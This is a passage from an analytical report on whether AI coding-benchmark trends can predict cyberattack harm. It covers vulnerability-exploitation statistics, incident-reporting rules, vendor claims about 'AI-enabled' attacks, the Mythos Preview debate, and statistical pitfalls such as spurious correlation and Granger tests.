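Suppose 20,000 CVEs come out every half-year. Attackers start exploiting 1% of them in the half-year of publication and another 0.25% in each of the next five half-years. Each half-year, they start exploiting 200 new flaws and 250 older ones, so the median flaw is an older one. If publications then jump by 45%, to 29,000, attackers start exploiting 290 new flaws and the same 250 older ones in that half-year. The median flaw is now a new one, although attackers are no quicker to exploit any given flaw than before.

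The counts behind the real median are in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of Garrity's study. As shares of each period's total, they are:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| on or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 days to a year after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10.4% | 11.3% |
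| more than 2 years after | 25.8% | 18.6% |

If attackers had become faster across the board, the combined share of the first two rows should have grown, but it only went from 38.0% to 38.6%. The median fell mainly because flaws more than two years old made up less of the list and flaws between a month and a year old made up more. A large increase in recent CVEs would have that effect. The match with the invented example isn't perfect, since 45% more new flaws should also have produced many more cases in the first month. Perhaps many of the extra flaws are not worth attacking.

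The second row, however, does show a sign of real acceleration. In 2025, attackers began exploiting an average of 40 flaws per half-year between 1 and 31 days after publication. In the first half of 2026, the figure was 75. This fits Google's finding that n-days account for most of the increase, and is probably the best evidence in either study that attackers now exploit published flaws sooner. Some of the increase could still come from the timing of catalogue entries. If a CVE entry comes out a week earlier, the same attack moves from the first row to the second. But the first row shrank by only 12 flaws per half-year, so earlier publication is unlikely to explain the whole increase of 35. The first row's 29.0% share in 2025 was itself unusual. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6% for 2024, and the share has now returned almost exactly to that level.

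### Vulnerabilities that AI found

Garrity also checked whether attackers favour the flaws that AI finds. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the sample combines Garrity's own list of CVEs from Anthropic's work with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities, or 1.3%. Garrity compares this with the 1.4% for all vulnerabilities and sees no sign that the flaws AI finds are more dangerous.

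The two percentages measure different things, because VulnCheck gets 1.4% by dividing all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, by the CVEs published in the same half-year. Attackers had exploited about 200 of those roughly 35,000 CVEs, or 0.6%, within a month. If most of the AI-found flaws are recent, attackers may have used them about twice as often as others of the same age. That could be because they include flaws in Windows and Linux, which are widely used. The rate for AI-found flaws is based on only 14 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

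A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only flaws whose finders said they had used AI, which criminals have no reason to do. The 1.3% therefore measures what happens to flaws that defenders find and report, not how many flaws attackers are finding.

### Caseloads, complaints and ransoms

The other series are closer to actual harm, but they depend even more on victims' choices. Verizon's annual breach report draws on cases from Verizon and many other organizations. The security company Tenable (2026) reports that exploiting a vulnerability was the most common way into a system, accounting for 31% of breaches in the 2026 edition. That share would also rise if attackers used stolen passwords less. A response company's caseload also grows whenever the company wins new customers.

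Verizon's report also suggests that AI could increase harm even if attackers don't use it. The median time to patch a vulnerability rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* adds that the median organization had about 50% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with than the year before. If AI finds flaws faster than defenders can fix them, attackers with ordinary tools will have more unpatched flaws to exploit, and a rise in coding scores might be followed by a rise in harm.

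Police figures leave out most cybercrime. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of it to law enforcement. Those who do report may not say what it cost them. For 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 3,156 ransomware complaints with losses of about $12.5 million, less than the $22 million ransom that one victim, the American health payments company Change Healthcare, paid that year. The FBI's total excludes lost business, repairs, and anything victims reported to a local FBI office instead of the complaint centre.

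Insurers see larger losses in more detail, but only for their own customers and only above the deductible. Their claims rise when more companies buy cover. Analysts can trace ransom payments because criminals usually demand cryptocurrency, whose transactions are public. They add up the payments to accounts they have linked to criminals, so the total for a past year tends to grow as they identify more accounts. Criminals also run websites where they name victims who have not paid. A count of those names leaves out anyone who paid quickly and includes victims the criminals made up.

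The AI Incident Database, the best-known database of its kind, takes submissions from the public, mostly based on news reports, and its editors decide what to include. Its counts therefore depend on press interest in AI as well as on harm. Unless somebody sorts the incidents, the counts would also combine accidents, such as OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face, with deliberate attacks and incidents unrelated to hacking. Security companies publish their own counts of "AI-enabled" attacks, which depend on how each company defines the term.

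### New reporting rules

Governments have been trying to get more victims to report incidents, and several of the new reporting duties fall within the period of rapid AI progress. The table gives their status as of late 2026.

| Duty | Who has to report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | listed companies, for incidents that matter to investors | began in December 2023 |
| EU's NIS2 Directive | medium and large organizations in important sectors | national laws due in October 2024, many of them late |
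| EU's Cyber Resilience Act | makers of products with digital elements | in force since 11 September 2026 |
| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | operators of critical infrastructure | not in force, final rule under White House review |
| US contractor rule | federal contractors who handle sensitive data | not in force as of October 2026 |

CIRCIA, the American law on incident reporting for critical infrastructure, would probably have the largest effect on US figures. Companies would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have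 to report incidents to CISA. The contractor rule also has a 72-hour limit (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*).

On 9 November 2026, CISA introduced a new reporting form, which has more detailed questions about the type of incident and uses MITRE ATT&CK terms for attackers' actions. This should improve the data, but a chart of incidents by type will have a break at that date even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

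In Europe, NIS2 requires organizations to give a first warning of an incident within 24 hours, but the start date varies because each country had to pass its own law. Germany's took effect in December 2025, more than a year late, and raised the number of organizations supervised by the federal cybersecurity agency from about 4,500 to about 29,500. A European total of reported incidents would therefore rise in steps as each country's law took effect.

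The Cyber Resilience Act is directly relevant to the lists of exploited vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance. Groups that look after open-source software have a similar duty for products they help to develop, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA runs the platform that receives the reports, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the platform opened on 11 September.

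Before that date, a manufacturer could often keep quiet about an attack. Some of what manufacturers now report will presumably reach the public lists, though authorities may delay passing on a report in certain conditions. Google's figures stop in August, so the new duty can't have affected them, but it may well affect the next edition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its large gain in hacking ability, also appeared in September. If the count of exploited vulnerabilities rises this winter, the model and the law will both be plausible explanations, and the dates won't help separate their effects.

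### Changes to the catalogues

The catalogues themselves have been less stable than a public record should be. In April 2025 CISA extended the contract that funds the CVE programme only hours before it ran out, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that a renegotiated contract has since removed the expiry date. But the near-lapse encouraged alternatives, among which CyberScoop lists an EU database and a numbering system based in Luxembourg. A flaw numbered only in one of these would be missing from every count based on CVEs.

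The National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity scores to CVE entries. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs it, says submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, they have added details only to the entries they consider most important. They also no longer routinely score entries that arrive with a severity score, and they have set aside the backlog from before March.

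The change doesn't affect the number of CVEs, because every entry still goes into the database, but it can affect counts by severity. Before April, an analyst could use NIST's score for many flaws. Now the only score is often the submitter's, and the submitter may be the company that made the faulty product. If such companies give their own flaws lower scores than NIST would, the number of "critical" vulnerabilities will fall. Rapid7's count of exploited flaws includes only those with a score of 7 or more. It rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, but the next figure may not be comparable.

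CISA also wants better data, and in September it published a plan for a "Quality Era" in the CVE programme. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts complained the agency had not released baseline measurements. Without them, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much of a later change in the data comes from the plan. CISA also stopped its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*), so anyone who built a series from those bulletins has to continue it from another source.

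### More reports from the same number of attacks

The effect of a reporting rule can be as large as any plausible effect of AI. The relationship is

recorded incidents = real incidents × reporting share

where the reporting share is the fraction of real incidents that reaches the statistic. Suppose there are 1,000 real incidents every year, and victims report 15% of them, as in the Justice Department's finding. The statistic shows 150. A new law then raises the reporting share to 25%, and the statistic shows 250. Recorded incidents have risen by 67% and harm has not changed at all. An analyst who still assumed a share of 15% would conclude that there had been 1,667 incidents.

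Google's monthly count of exploited vulnerabilities coincidentally also rose by 67%. The size of that rise doesn't rule out changes in reporting as the full explanation, though nothing suggests that they are.

Recorded incidents can rise even when real incidents fall. If real incidents fell from 1,000 to 800 while the share recorded rose from 15% to 25%, recorded incidents would rise by a third, from 150 to 200. If real incidents instead stayed at 1,000 and the share rose gradually over five years, recorded incidents would grow by about 11% a year. Coding scores have also risen every year, so the two would appear to move together.

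Dividing the number of reports by the share of incidents reported would correct for this, but nobody knows that share well enough. If it lay between 20% and 30% after the new law, 250 reports could mean anything from 833 to 1,250 real incidents, and harm could have fallen by as much as 17% or risen by as much as 25%. Following a group whose reporting duties stayed the same is safer. Federal civilian agencies already report to CISA, so the infrastructure law should not change their numbers much, although they are not typical victims. VulnCheck's bait machines could serve a similar purpose if the company kept the same kinds of machine running for years.

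### When one attack outweighs the rest

Even a perfect count of attacks would not measure how much damage each one did. Losses from cyberattacks are heavy-tailed, meaning a few enormous cases account for much of the total. UnitedHealth put the cost of the 2024 attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare at about $3 billion, equal to nearly a fifth of the $16.6 billion in losses that the FBI recorded from all internet crime that year. In a count of ransomware attacks, it is one case among thousands. The attackers got in with a stolen password, so skill at finding flaws in code had little to do with the year's most expensive intrusion.

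Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which

chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss, and α controls how quickly large losses become rare. In an invented case with 1,000 attacks a year, a smallest loss of $10,000 and an α of 1, an average of 100 attacks a year cost more than $100,000, ten cost more than $1 million and one costs more than $10 million. An attack that costs more than $100 million happens about once in ten years. Losses below $10 million total about $69 million a year, so that one attack costs more than all of them combined in the year it happens.

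If AI doubled the number of attacks to 2,000 a year and changed nothing else, a reliable count would show the increase within a year. A record of the largest losses might not show it for a long time. The chance of at least one attack causing over $100 million in losses in five years would rise from 39% to 63%, leaving a 37% chance of none. Conversely, a single such attack in the year after a new model came out would sharply increase recorded losses, even though it could easily have happened without the model.

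One compromise is to count only attacks that cost more than a set amount. In this example, attacks costing over $1 million would rise from about ten a year to about twenty, which would seldom happen by chance alone, and the many trivial attacks would no longer obscure the serious ones. However, this requires knowing what each attack cost, and most victims are not required to disclose that.

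## Commercial interests and the label "AI-enabled"

Most incident statistics don't record whether the attacker used AI. Somebody has to judge that separately, and the organizations best placed to do so usually have a commercial interest in the answer. Their figures differ widely, partly because they use labels like "AI-enabled" for different things.

### How investigators recognize AI in an attack

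| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in malware | a model probably wrote the code, or the malware sends requests to one | whether AI made the attack more successful |
| An AI provider's logs | what the attacker asked for and received | work done with other providers' models or on private machines |
| The attacker's own files | how the attacker set up and directed the model | how common such use is |
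| Speed | the intruder had probably automated some steps | whether a model or an ordinary script did the work |
| An analyst's judgement about a group | the group has probably used AI for something | which of its attacks involved AI |

In 2025, Russian state hackers used a program called LAMEHUG, probably against Ukrainian government offices. It left unusually clear evidence of AI use because it contained ready-made prompts. It sent these to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, which returned commands for gathering documents. But CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) judged LAMEHUG no more effective than traditional malware, so the use of AI in an attack does not by itself make the attack more dangerous.

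LAMEHUG reached its model through Hugging Face's hosting service, so an outside company could in principle have seen the requests. PromptLock, an experimental ransomware prototype, got its code from an open-weight model on the operator's own infrastructure, as Markovic (2026) describes in *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns*, so no provider has a log of the requests. Investigators can sometimes recover such requests from the attacker's machines. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of Gambit Security, which got into an attacker's private servers and found the attacker's instructions to Claude Code.

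Speed is weaker evidence. CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to a second one. The average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2025, and CrowdStrike links the latest drop to AI. But the average fell by 14 minutes in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. One of the main examples of speed in CrowdStrike's report is an intruder who tried to copy a law firm's files within four minutes, after talking an employee into granting remote access. The intruder used an ordinary file-transfer program, and the report doesn't mention AI in this case. Still, the largest yearly drop, 40%, came in 2025, so AI may have contributed.

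### CrowdStrike's 89% increase

CrowdStrike, which sells security software, reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. The label applies to groups rather than individual attacks. One of the groups CrowdStrike names used AI to translate messages that trick people into installing malware. If that is enough to make a group "AI-enabled", the count may include all of its attacks, even those that didn't involve AI. The report's chapter on AI doesn't define the term or give the total number of attacks in either year.

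In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) shortened the finding to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, also began by reporting that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled, but gave the original wording in the next sentence. In the same press release, CrowdStrike misreported its report's 42% increase in zero-days exploited before disclosure as 42% of all vulnerabilities.

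CrowdStrike could have arrived at 89% in two ways. First, it may have compared attacks by the groups it knew to be using AI in 2024 with attacks by a longer list of such groups in 2025. Suppose there are 20 groups, each carrying out 100 attacks a year, and analysts know of 10 that use AI in the first year and 19 in the second. Attacks by AI-enabled groups then rise from 1,000 to 1,900, or 90%, while the total stays at 2,000. A count like this would tend to rise with coding scores regardless of any change in harm, because better models attract more users, including criminals.

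Alternatively, CrowdStrike may have taken a single list of groups and compared their attacks in both years. It says that most groups that took up AI increased their attacks, which suggests it used this method. This method is better, but analysts are more likely to catch a group using AI if the group is very active, so a list drawn up at the end of 2025 would favour groups that had just had a busy year. The report also doesn't compare these groups with groups that aren't known to use AI. If the other groups' attacks had risen by, say, 80%, AI would explain little of the 89% increase.

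For at least one group, though, AI probably mattered a good deal. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group that gets its members hired by foreign companies under false identities, doubled its activity in 2025. It uses AI to invent the identities, manage many accounts and do the programming work. Better coding models could let each member hold more jobs, so a model's coding skill could increase harm here even if the model had no hacking skill.

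### The 84% from a survey of victims

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) publicized a survey by Semperis, which sells protection for login and identity systems. The headline applies the 84% figure to attacks, but the article's first sentence applies it to surveyed victims. The difference matters because 69% of respondents had faced several attacks within a year. If every victim had suffered three attacks, each with an independent 46% chance of involving AI, about 84% of victims would have faced at least one attack that involved it.

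Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* itself applies the 84% to attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". In the same report, 40% of respondents reported an "AI-based" attack, and 44% of victims said attackers had exploited the company's own AI agents or systems. These two figures add up to exactly 84%, which may be a coincidence but suggests that Semperis combined them. If it did, more than half of the headline figure concerns attacks on AI systems rather than attacks carried out with AI, and the figure could rise simply because companies installed more AI agents.

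Semperis' online summary doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The sample was probably large enough, since Semperis (2025) surveyed nearly 1,500 organizations for the previous edition. A bigger problem is that respondents often can't know whether an attacker used AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that many victims never investigate an attack deeply enough to find out.

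The *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) from Proofpoint, another security company, states that 65% of the ransomware victims it surveyed "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. But a victim sees only the attack that happened and can't compare it with the same attack without AI.

### The withdrawn 80%

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported that 80.83% of 2,811 ransomware attacks came from groups that use AI (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells tools for managing cyber risk.

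The percentage seems to come from a table in the paper that lists ten "AI-associated" ransomware groups. Their attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. Without Play and Medusa, the sum is 2,272, the number of attacks that Siegel and colleagues attribute to AI-enabled groups. The 80% therefore appears to be the share of the ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them. It leaves out every other ransomware group and doesn't measure how many of the attacks involved AI.

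The paper also used the label very loosely, giving WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, said the claim that they used AI was untrue and that the paper offered no evidence for it.

MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025 and said it was being updated. Siegel responded to the criticism by saying the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Those points are reasonable, but the paper's subtitle called 80% of attacks "AI-Driven". CAMS, the research group behind the paper, also wrote in its *Newsletter #59* (2025) that AI now powered 80% of attacks.

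### Who gains from which answer

Security companies can use a new kind of attacker to sell new products, and CrowdStrike's report ends with a section on the company's products. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that security marketers frequently announce an AI revolution in cybercrime, but argues that AI isn't yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime.

AI companies can benefit from announcing that a new model is dangerous. The announcement advertises the model's capabilities, and withholding the model makes the company look responsible. But companies also have a reason to keep quiet about criminals who use their products, because misuse brings bad publicity and possibly regulation.

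A company that has lost its customers' data may prefer to blame a sophisticated attacker using AI rather than admit that it left a known flaw unpatched for months. That would raise the figures for AI-enabled attacks in surveys of victims, though it is hard to say by how much.

Other organizations gain if the threat looks small. Developers of open-weight models could face tighter rules if their models were used in many attacks. AISLE, the startup that tested small models on flaws from the Mythos Preview announcement, sells its own security tools and looks more competitive if Mythos is not unusually capable. Some commentators attract readers by debunking hype.

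Findings that go against the publisher's interest deserve extra weight. VulnCheck sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, yet Garrity described AI's effect on exploitation as modest. CrowdStrike reached a similar verdict on LAMEHUG and likewise thinks AI has mainly improved existing attack methods. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) draws much the same conclusion from research released around the Black Hat security conference in August.

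### Whether Anthropic overstated Mythos Preview

The announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 set off a public argument about Anthropic's motives. Critics said that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's importance for security to the press. They pointed out that its benchmark scores seemed to continue the existing trend and that no disaster had visibly followed. AISLE's results added to the doubts by suggesting that older models could also find serious flaws if given enough computing power and guidance.

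Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, answered the critics but called himself "50/50" on the question. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, and had made an alarmed video about the model. The main points of the defence were:

- The benchmarks that the critics cited didn't test what worried people most, the ability to find serious new flaws in important software.
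- Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 25 in January to 423 in April.
- Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for one version of Firefox, while Opus 4.6 produced two.
- Anthropic had published hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of vulnerabilities it hadn't yet disclosed. Nobody can reconstruct a report from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can check that the two match.

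The Firefox fixes are the hardest of these to interpret, because the number of fixes also depends on how hard people look for flaws. Fixes had already risen to about 65 a month in February and March, when the searchers were using the older Opus 4.6 with better software around it. Wiblin acknowledges this and credits both the software and the new model. The comparison of exploits is stronger evidence, although it came from Anthropic. The hashes can prove that Anthropic had written its reports by a certain date, but not that the flaws were serious.

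The absence of disasters is weak evidence for the critics, since few people had access to the model. Wiblin adds that safeguards may have worked, that criminals may be slow to change their methods, and that some break-ins may have gone unnoticed.

Wiblin withdrew one claim from the video, that Mythos was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". iPhones are especially hard to break into, and a model that finds many flaws may still be unable to combine enough of them to get in.

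Epoch AI later estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, which supports Anthropic's claims about exploitation. The evidence for its claims about finding vulnerabilities is less complete, because few of Claude's reported findings had become public CVEs when Garrity checked. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the model sound impressive, but the model was also unusually good at writing exploits. At least one of the boldest claims about it came from a commentator rather than the company.

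### Why interested sources are hard to do without

AI providers, victims and response companies hold most of the evidence, so excluding every source with a commercial interest would leave little. The public knows about the GTG-1002 espionage campaign because Anthropic announced it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes that governments investigate incidents themselves and set up an exchange where AI providers, cloud companies and others would share what they observe.

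A growing bias would distort a test of whether coding scores lead harm much more than a constant one would. If a company always reported twice as many AI-enabled attacks as there were, its series would still rise and fall at the right times. But AI has become a better selling point since 2023, so companies may have applied the label more freely each year, while coding scores were also rising.

### Four checks on a published figure

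A figure can be used to track harm over time if its definition and sample stay the same, its publisher states the denominator, and outsiders can examine the method. Security companies can meet at least some of these conditions. Sophos (2026) states that its ransomware survey covered 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, all from organizations that had been attacked in the previous year. It also gives the months when it collected responses.

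Microsoft's latest annual security report has a better figure than CrowdStrike's 89%. According to Markovic, intruders got in by phishing in 23% of the cases that Microsoft's response team handled in the year to June 2026, up from 7% the year before.

| Check | Microsoft's phishing figure |
|---|---|
| Fixed definition | probably passes: it concerns how the intruder got in, which doesn't require a judgement about AI |
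| Stated denominator | mostly passes: intrusions investigated in a stated period, though Markovic doesn't give their number |
| Unchanged sample | fails: different customers call Microsoft for help each year |
| Open method | fails: outsiders can't examine the cases |

Exploits against public-facing software also rose, from 15% to 24% of cases, so the two routes together went from 22% to 47%. Other routes may have become much less common, or Microsoft's investigators may have left fewer cases unexplained. In the latter case, both shares could have risen without any change in what attackers did. Microsoft could settle this by publishing the number of unexplained cases in each year.

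Even if phishing's share really tripled, that would not show that AI was the cause. But a researcher could compare that share with coding scores and know roughly what might be wrong with it. That isn't possible with the 89% figure until CrowdStrike explains whom it counts as an AI-enabled adversary. For comparisons with coding scores, a consistent count of all attacks of one type is safer than a count of attacks labelled AI-enabled, even though it includes many that didn't involve AI.

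## Testing whether benchmark trends predict incident trends

Suppose a researcher has a consistent count of one type of attack and a coding index that has kept its meaning. The simplest test is a regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts the count from earlier scores:

incidents in quarter t = a + b × (coding score in quarter t − k) + error

Here k is the supposed lead in quarters, b is the number of extra incidents that follow each extra point of score, and a is a constant. The score gives a useful warning only if b is positive and the score improves on a forecast made from past incidents alone, including in quarters that the researcher did not use to fit the line.

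No published study seems to have regressed incident trends on a coding benchmark or on a capability index such as Epoch AI's. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, sets three measures of AI progress side by side but declines to combine them into one trend or to estimate the likelihood of incidents from them. One obstacle is the lack of data on harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no public source with complete figures, for any year, on how many large financial firms suffer breaches from AI-enabled attacks. Even with a good count, the cause of a rise would be unclear. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that trends in incident reports may come from attackers' use of AI or from something unrelated.

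### A test of ChatGPT's release

The nearest published test uses a date instead of a score. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for a change in cybercrime after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They used two public collections of reports. AbuseIPDB lists internet addresses that people have reported for attacks or spam, with 464 million entries from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse had 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from January 2021 to October 2023. For each collection they fitted the line

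weekly reports = β₀ + β₁ × week + β₂ × after + β₃ × weeks since release

where "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β₂ measures a sudden jump and β₃ a change in the rate of growth.

Weekly reports to AbuseIPDB jumped by 1.12 million, about a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted for that date. Weekly reports to Chainabuse jumped by 722, about three-quarters of the predicted number. On AbuseIPDB the growth rate then fell by 16,670 reports a week, which Luu and Samuel call trivial next to the jump. But that loss accumulates, and by the end of October 2023 it would have cancelled about 70% of the jump, though the estimate is too uncertain to say whether it did. On Chainabuse, growth appeared to speed up after the release. When Luu and Samuel adjusted for the similarity between consecutive weeks, the jump was still statistically significant but the faster growth was not.

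The jumps are probably real changes in the number of reports, but linking them to ChatGPT is much harder because anything else that changed around the same time could have produced the same result. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt nineteen days before the release. Luu and Samuel control for the price of Bitcoin, which captures only part of such a shock. AbuseIPDB's total also grows when more administrators sign up to report. By contrast, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes that phishing counts from an industry group seem to have stayed stable after ChatGPT came out, although one might naively have expected a large increase in reported attacks.

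### Why unrelated series can match

A study of scores over several years would have more data than a study of one date, but it would face a worse problem. Any two series that each move steadily in one direction will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. In 1926 the British statistician Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 between the share of marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate from 1866 to 1911, when both were falling.

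Two unrelated series can appear related even without steady trends. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The usual significance test should give a false positive for about 5% of pairs, but it did so for about three-quarters. The test fails here because it assumes independent errors, while a random walk that has drifted upwards tends to stay high for a long time.

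The next table gives an invented example. The coding score rises by an average of 4 points a quarter, and the number of incidents rises by an average of 10. The quarterly deviations from those averages are unrelated to each other.

| Quarter | Coding score | Incidents | Change in score | Change in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 25 | 113 | 5 | 13 |
| 3 | 28 | 125 | 3 | 12 |
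| 4 | 34 | 134 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 38 | 140 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 40 | 151 | 2 | 11 |
| 7 | 45 | 159 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 48 | 166 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 52 | 180 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 | 58 | 191 | 6 | 11 |
| 11 | 61 | 203 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 | 63 | 211 | 2 | 8 |
| 13 | 68 | 224 | 5 | 13 |
| 14 | 72 | 233 | 4 | 9 |
| 15 | 77 | 240 | 5 | 7 |
| 16 | 80 | 250 | 3 | 10 |

The correlation between the score and the number of incidents is 0.998. In a regression, each additional point of score would be associated with 2.5 more incidents, and the score would explain 99.6% of the variation. But the correlation between their quarterly changes is 0.04, so a large rise in incidents is no more likely in a quarter when the score jumps than in any other.

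Researchers should therefore start with the quarterly changes, although this removes the long-run growth that worries people. If better coding models added a steady ten incidents every quarter, an analysis of the changes would not detect the effect. Economists have tests for whether two drifting series keep a stable long-run relationship, but sixteen quarters are far too few for those tests to be reliable.

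### How much 15 changes can show

With 15 pairs of changes, a correlation has to be above about 0.51, or below −0.51, to count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where n is the number of pairs and t is the cut-off from a standard table, here 2.16.

A real link would often miss that threshold by chance. The true correlation would need to be about 0.67 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, meaning that changes in the coding score account for 45% of the variation in quarterly changes in incidents. That is a lot to expect when a new law or a single active gang can also change the number of incidents.

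If the true correlation were 0.3, which would still be worth knowing about, a test on 15 quarterly changes would have about a 19% chance of detecting it, so finding nothing would tell the researcher very little. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 85 quarterly changes, or 21 years of data. With 15 changes, an estimate would have to be at least 0.51 to be significant, which overstates the true correlation by 70% or more. A significant result from a short series is therefore likely to be an overestimate.

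Delays that spread an effect over several quarters make detection even harder. In the earlier distributed-lag example, 20% of an effect appears in the same quarter, 50% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the score's changes are independent from one quarter to the next, the best correlation at any single lag is 0.81, even if nothing else affects incidents. If other influences cause as much variation in incidents as AI does, that correlation falls to about 0.57, and the study would detect the correlation only a little more than half the time.

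Few coding benchmarks have lasted sixteen quarters. Switching from quarterly to monthly data gives three times as many points but doesn't add much information, because the best score changes only when somebody releases a better model, and incident counts in neighbouring months tend to be similar. The effective sample size is closer to the number of large advances, which is small.

### The Granger test

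In 1969 Granger had proposed a way to test whether one series helps to forecast another. The researcher first predicts the change in incidents from earlier changes in incidents, then adds earlier changes in the coding score and checks whether the errors shrink by more than chance would explain. With two lags, the second forecast is

ΔH(t) = a + c₁ΔH(t − 1) + c₂ΔH(t − 2) + b₁ΔS(t − 1) + b₂ΔS(t − 2) + error

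where ΔH is the change in incidents and ΔS the change in score. The test statistic is

F = [(R₀ − R₁) / q] / [R₁ / (n − k)]

R₀ and R₁ are the sums of squared errors for the forecasts without and with the scores, q is the number of score terms, n is the number of usable quarters, and k is the number of coefficients in the forecast with the scores.

With 15 changes and two lags, 13 quarters are usable and the longer forecast has five coefficients. F must exceed 4.46, so adding the scores must remove at least 53% of the squared error. With four lags, 11 quarters are usable for nine coefficients, and the scores must remove more than 97%. Researchers can therefore hardly test whether harm takes a year to appear with this much data.

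Trying different lags until one works can produce a significant result by chance. Testing five coding benchmarks at four lags each against three counts of harm takes 60 tests, and about three of them will be significant at the 5% level even if no coding score predicts anything. A reader who sees only the best result can't tell whether it is one of these false positives. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests corrects for this, but a simple correlation over 15 changes would then have to reach about 0.77 to count as significant.

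Economists say that a series that passes this test "Granger-causes" the other. The name is misleading because the test only shows that one series helps predict the other, as a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. Prediction might be enough for an early warning, but it would have to stay accurate when companies change who can use their models.

The test should also include earlier hacking scores. If coding scores no longer improve the forecast once hacking scores are included, there is no reason to prefer coding scores, which are the less direct measure. However, including hacking scores adds more coefficients to a model that already has too many.

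### Other influences on the number of attacks

Coding scores are not the only thing that has changed since 2022. A regression would have to deal with at least five other influences.

| Influence | How it could mislead | What a researcher could use |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | pays for better models and for more searching, by both sides | security budgets, value of model credits |
| Exposed software | gives attackers more targets in the years when scores rise | regular scans of systems reachable from the internet |
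| Geopolitics | a war brings attacks whatever models can do | a separate count of attacks by states |
| Law enforcement | arrests and seizures hide a rise that would have occurred | dates of police operations |
| Defenders' use of AI | cancels some of what attackers gain | dates of access, time taken to fix flaws |

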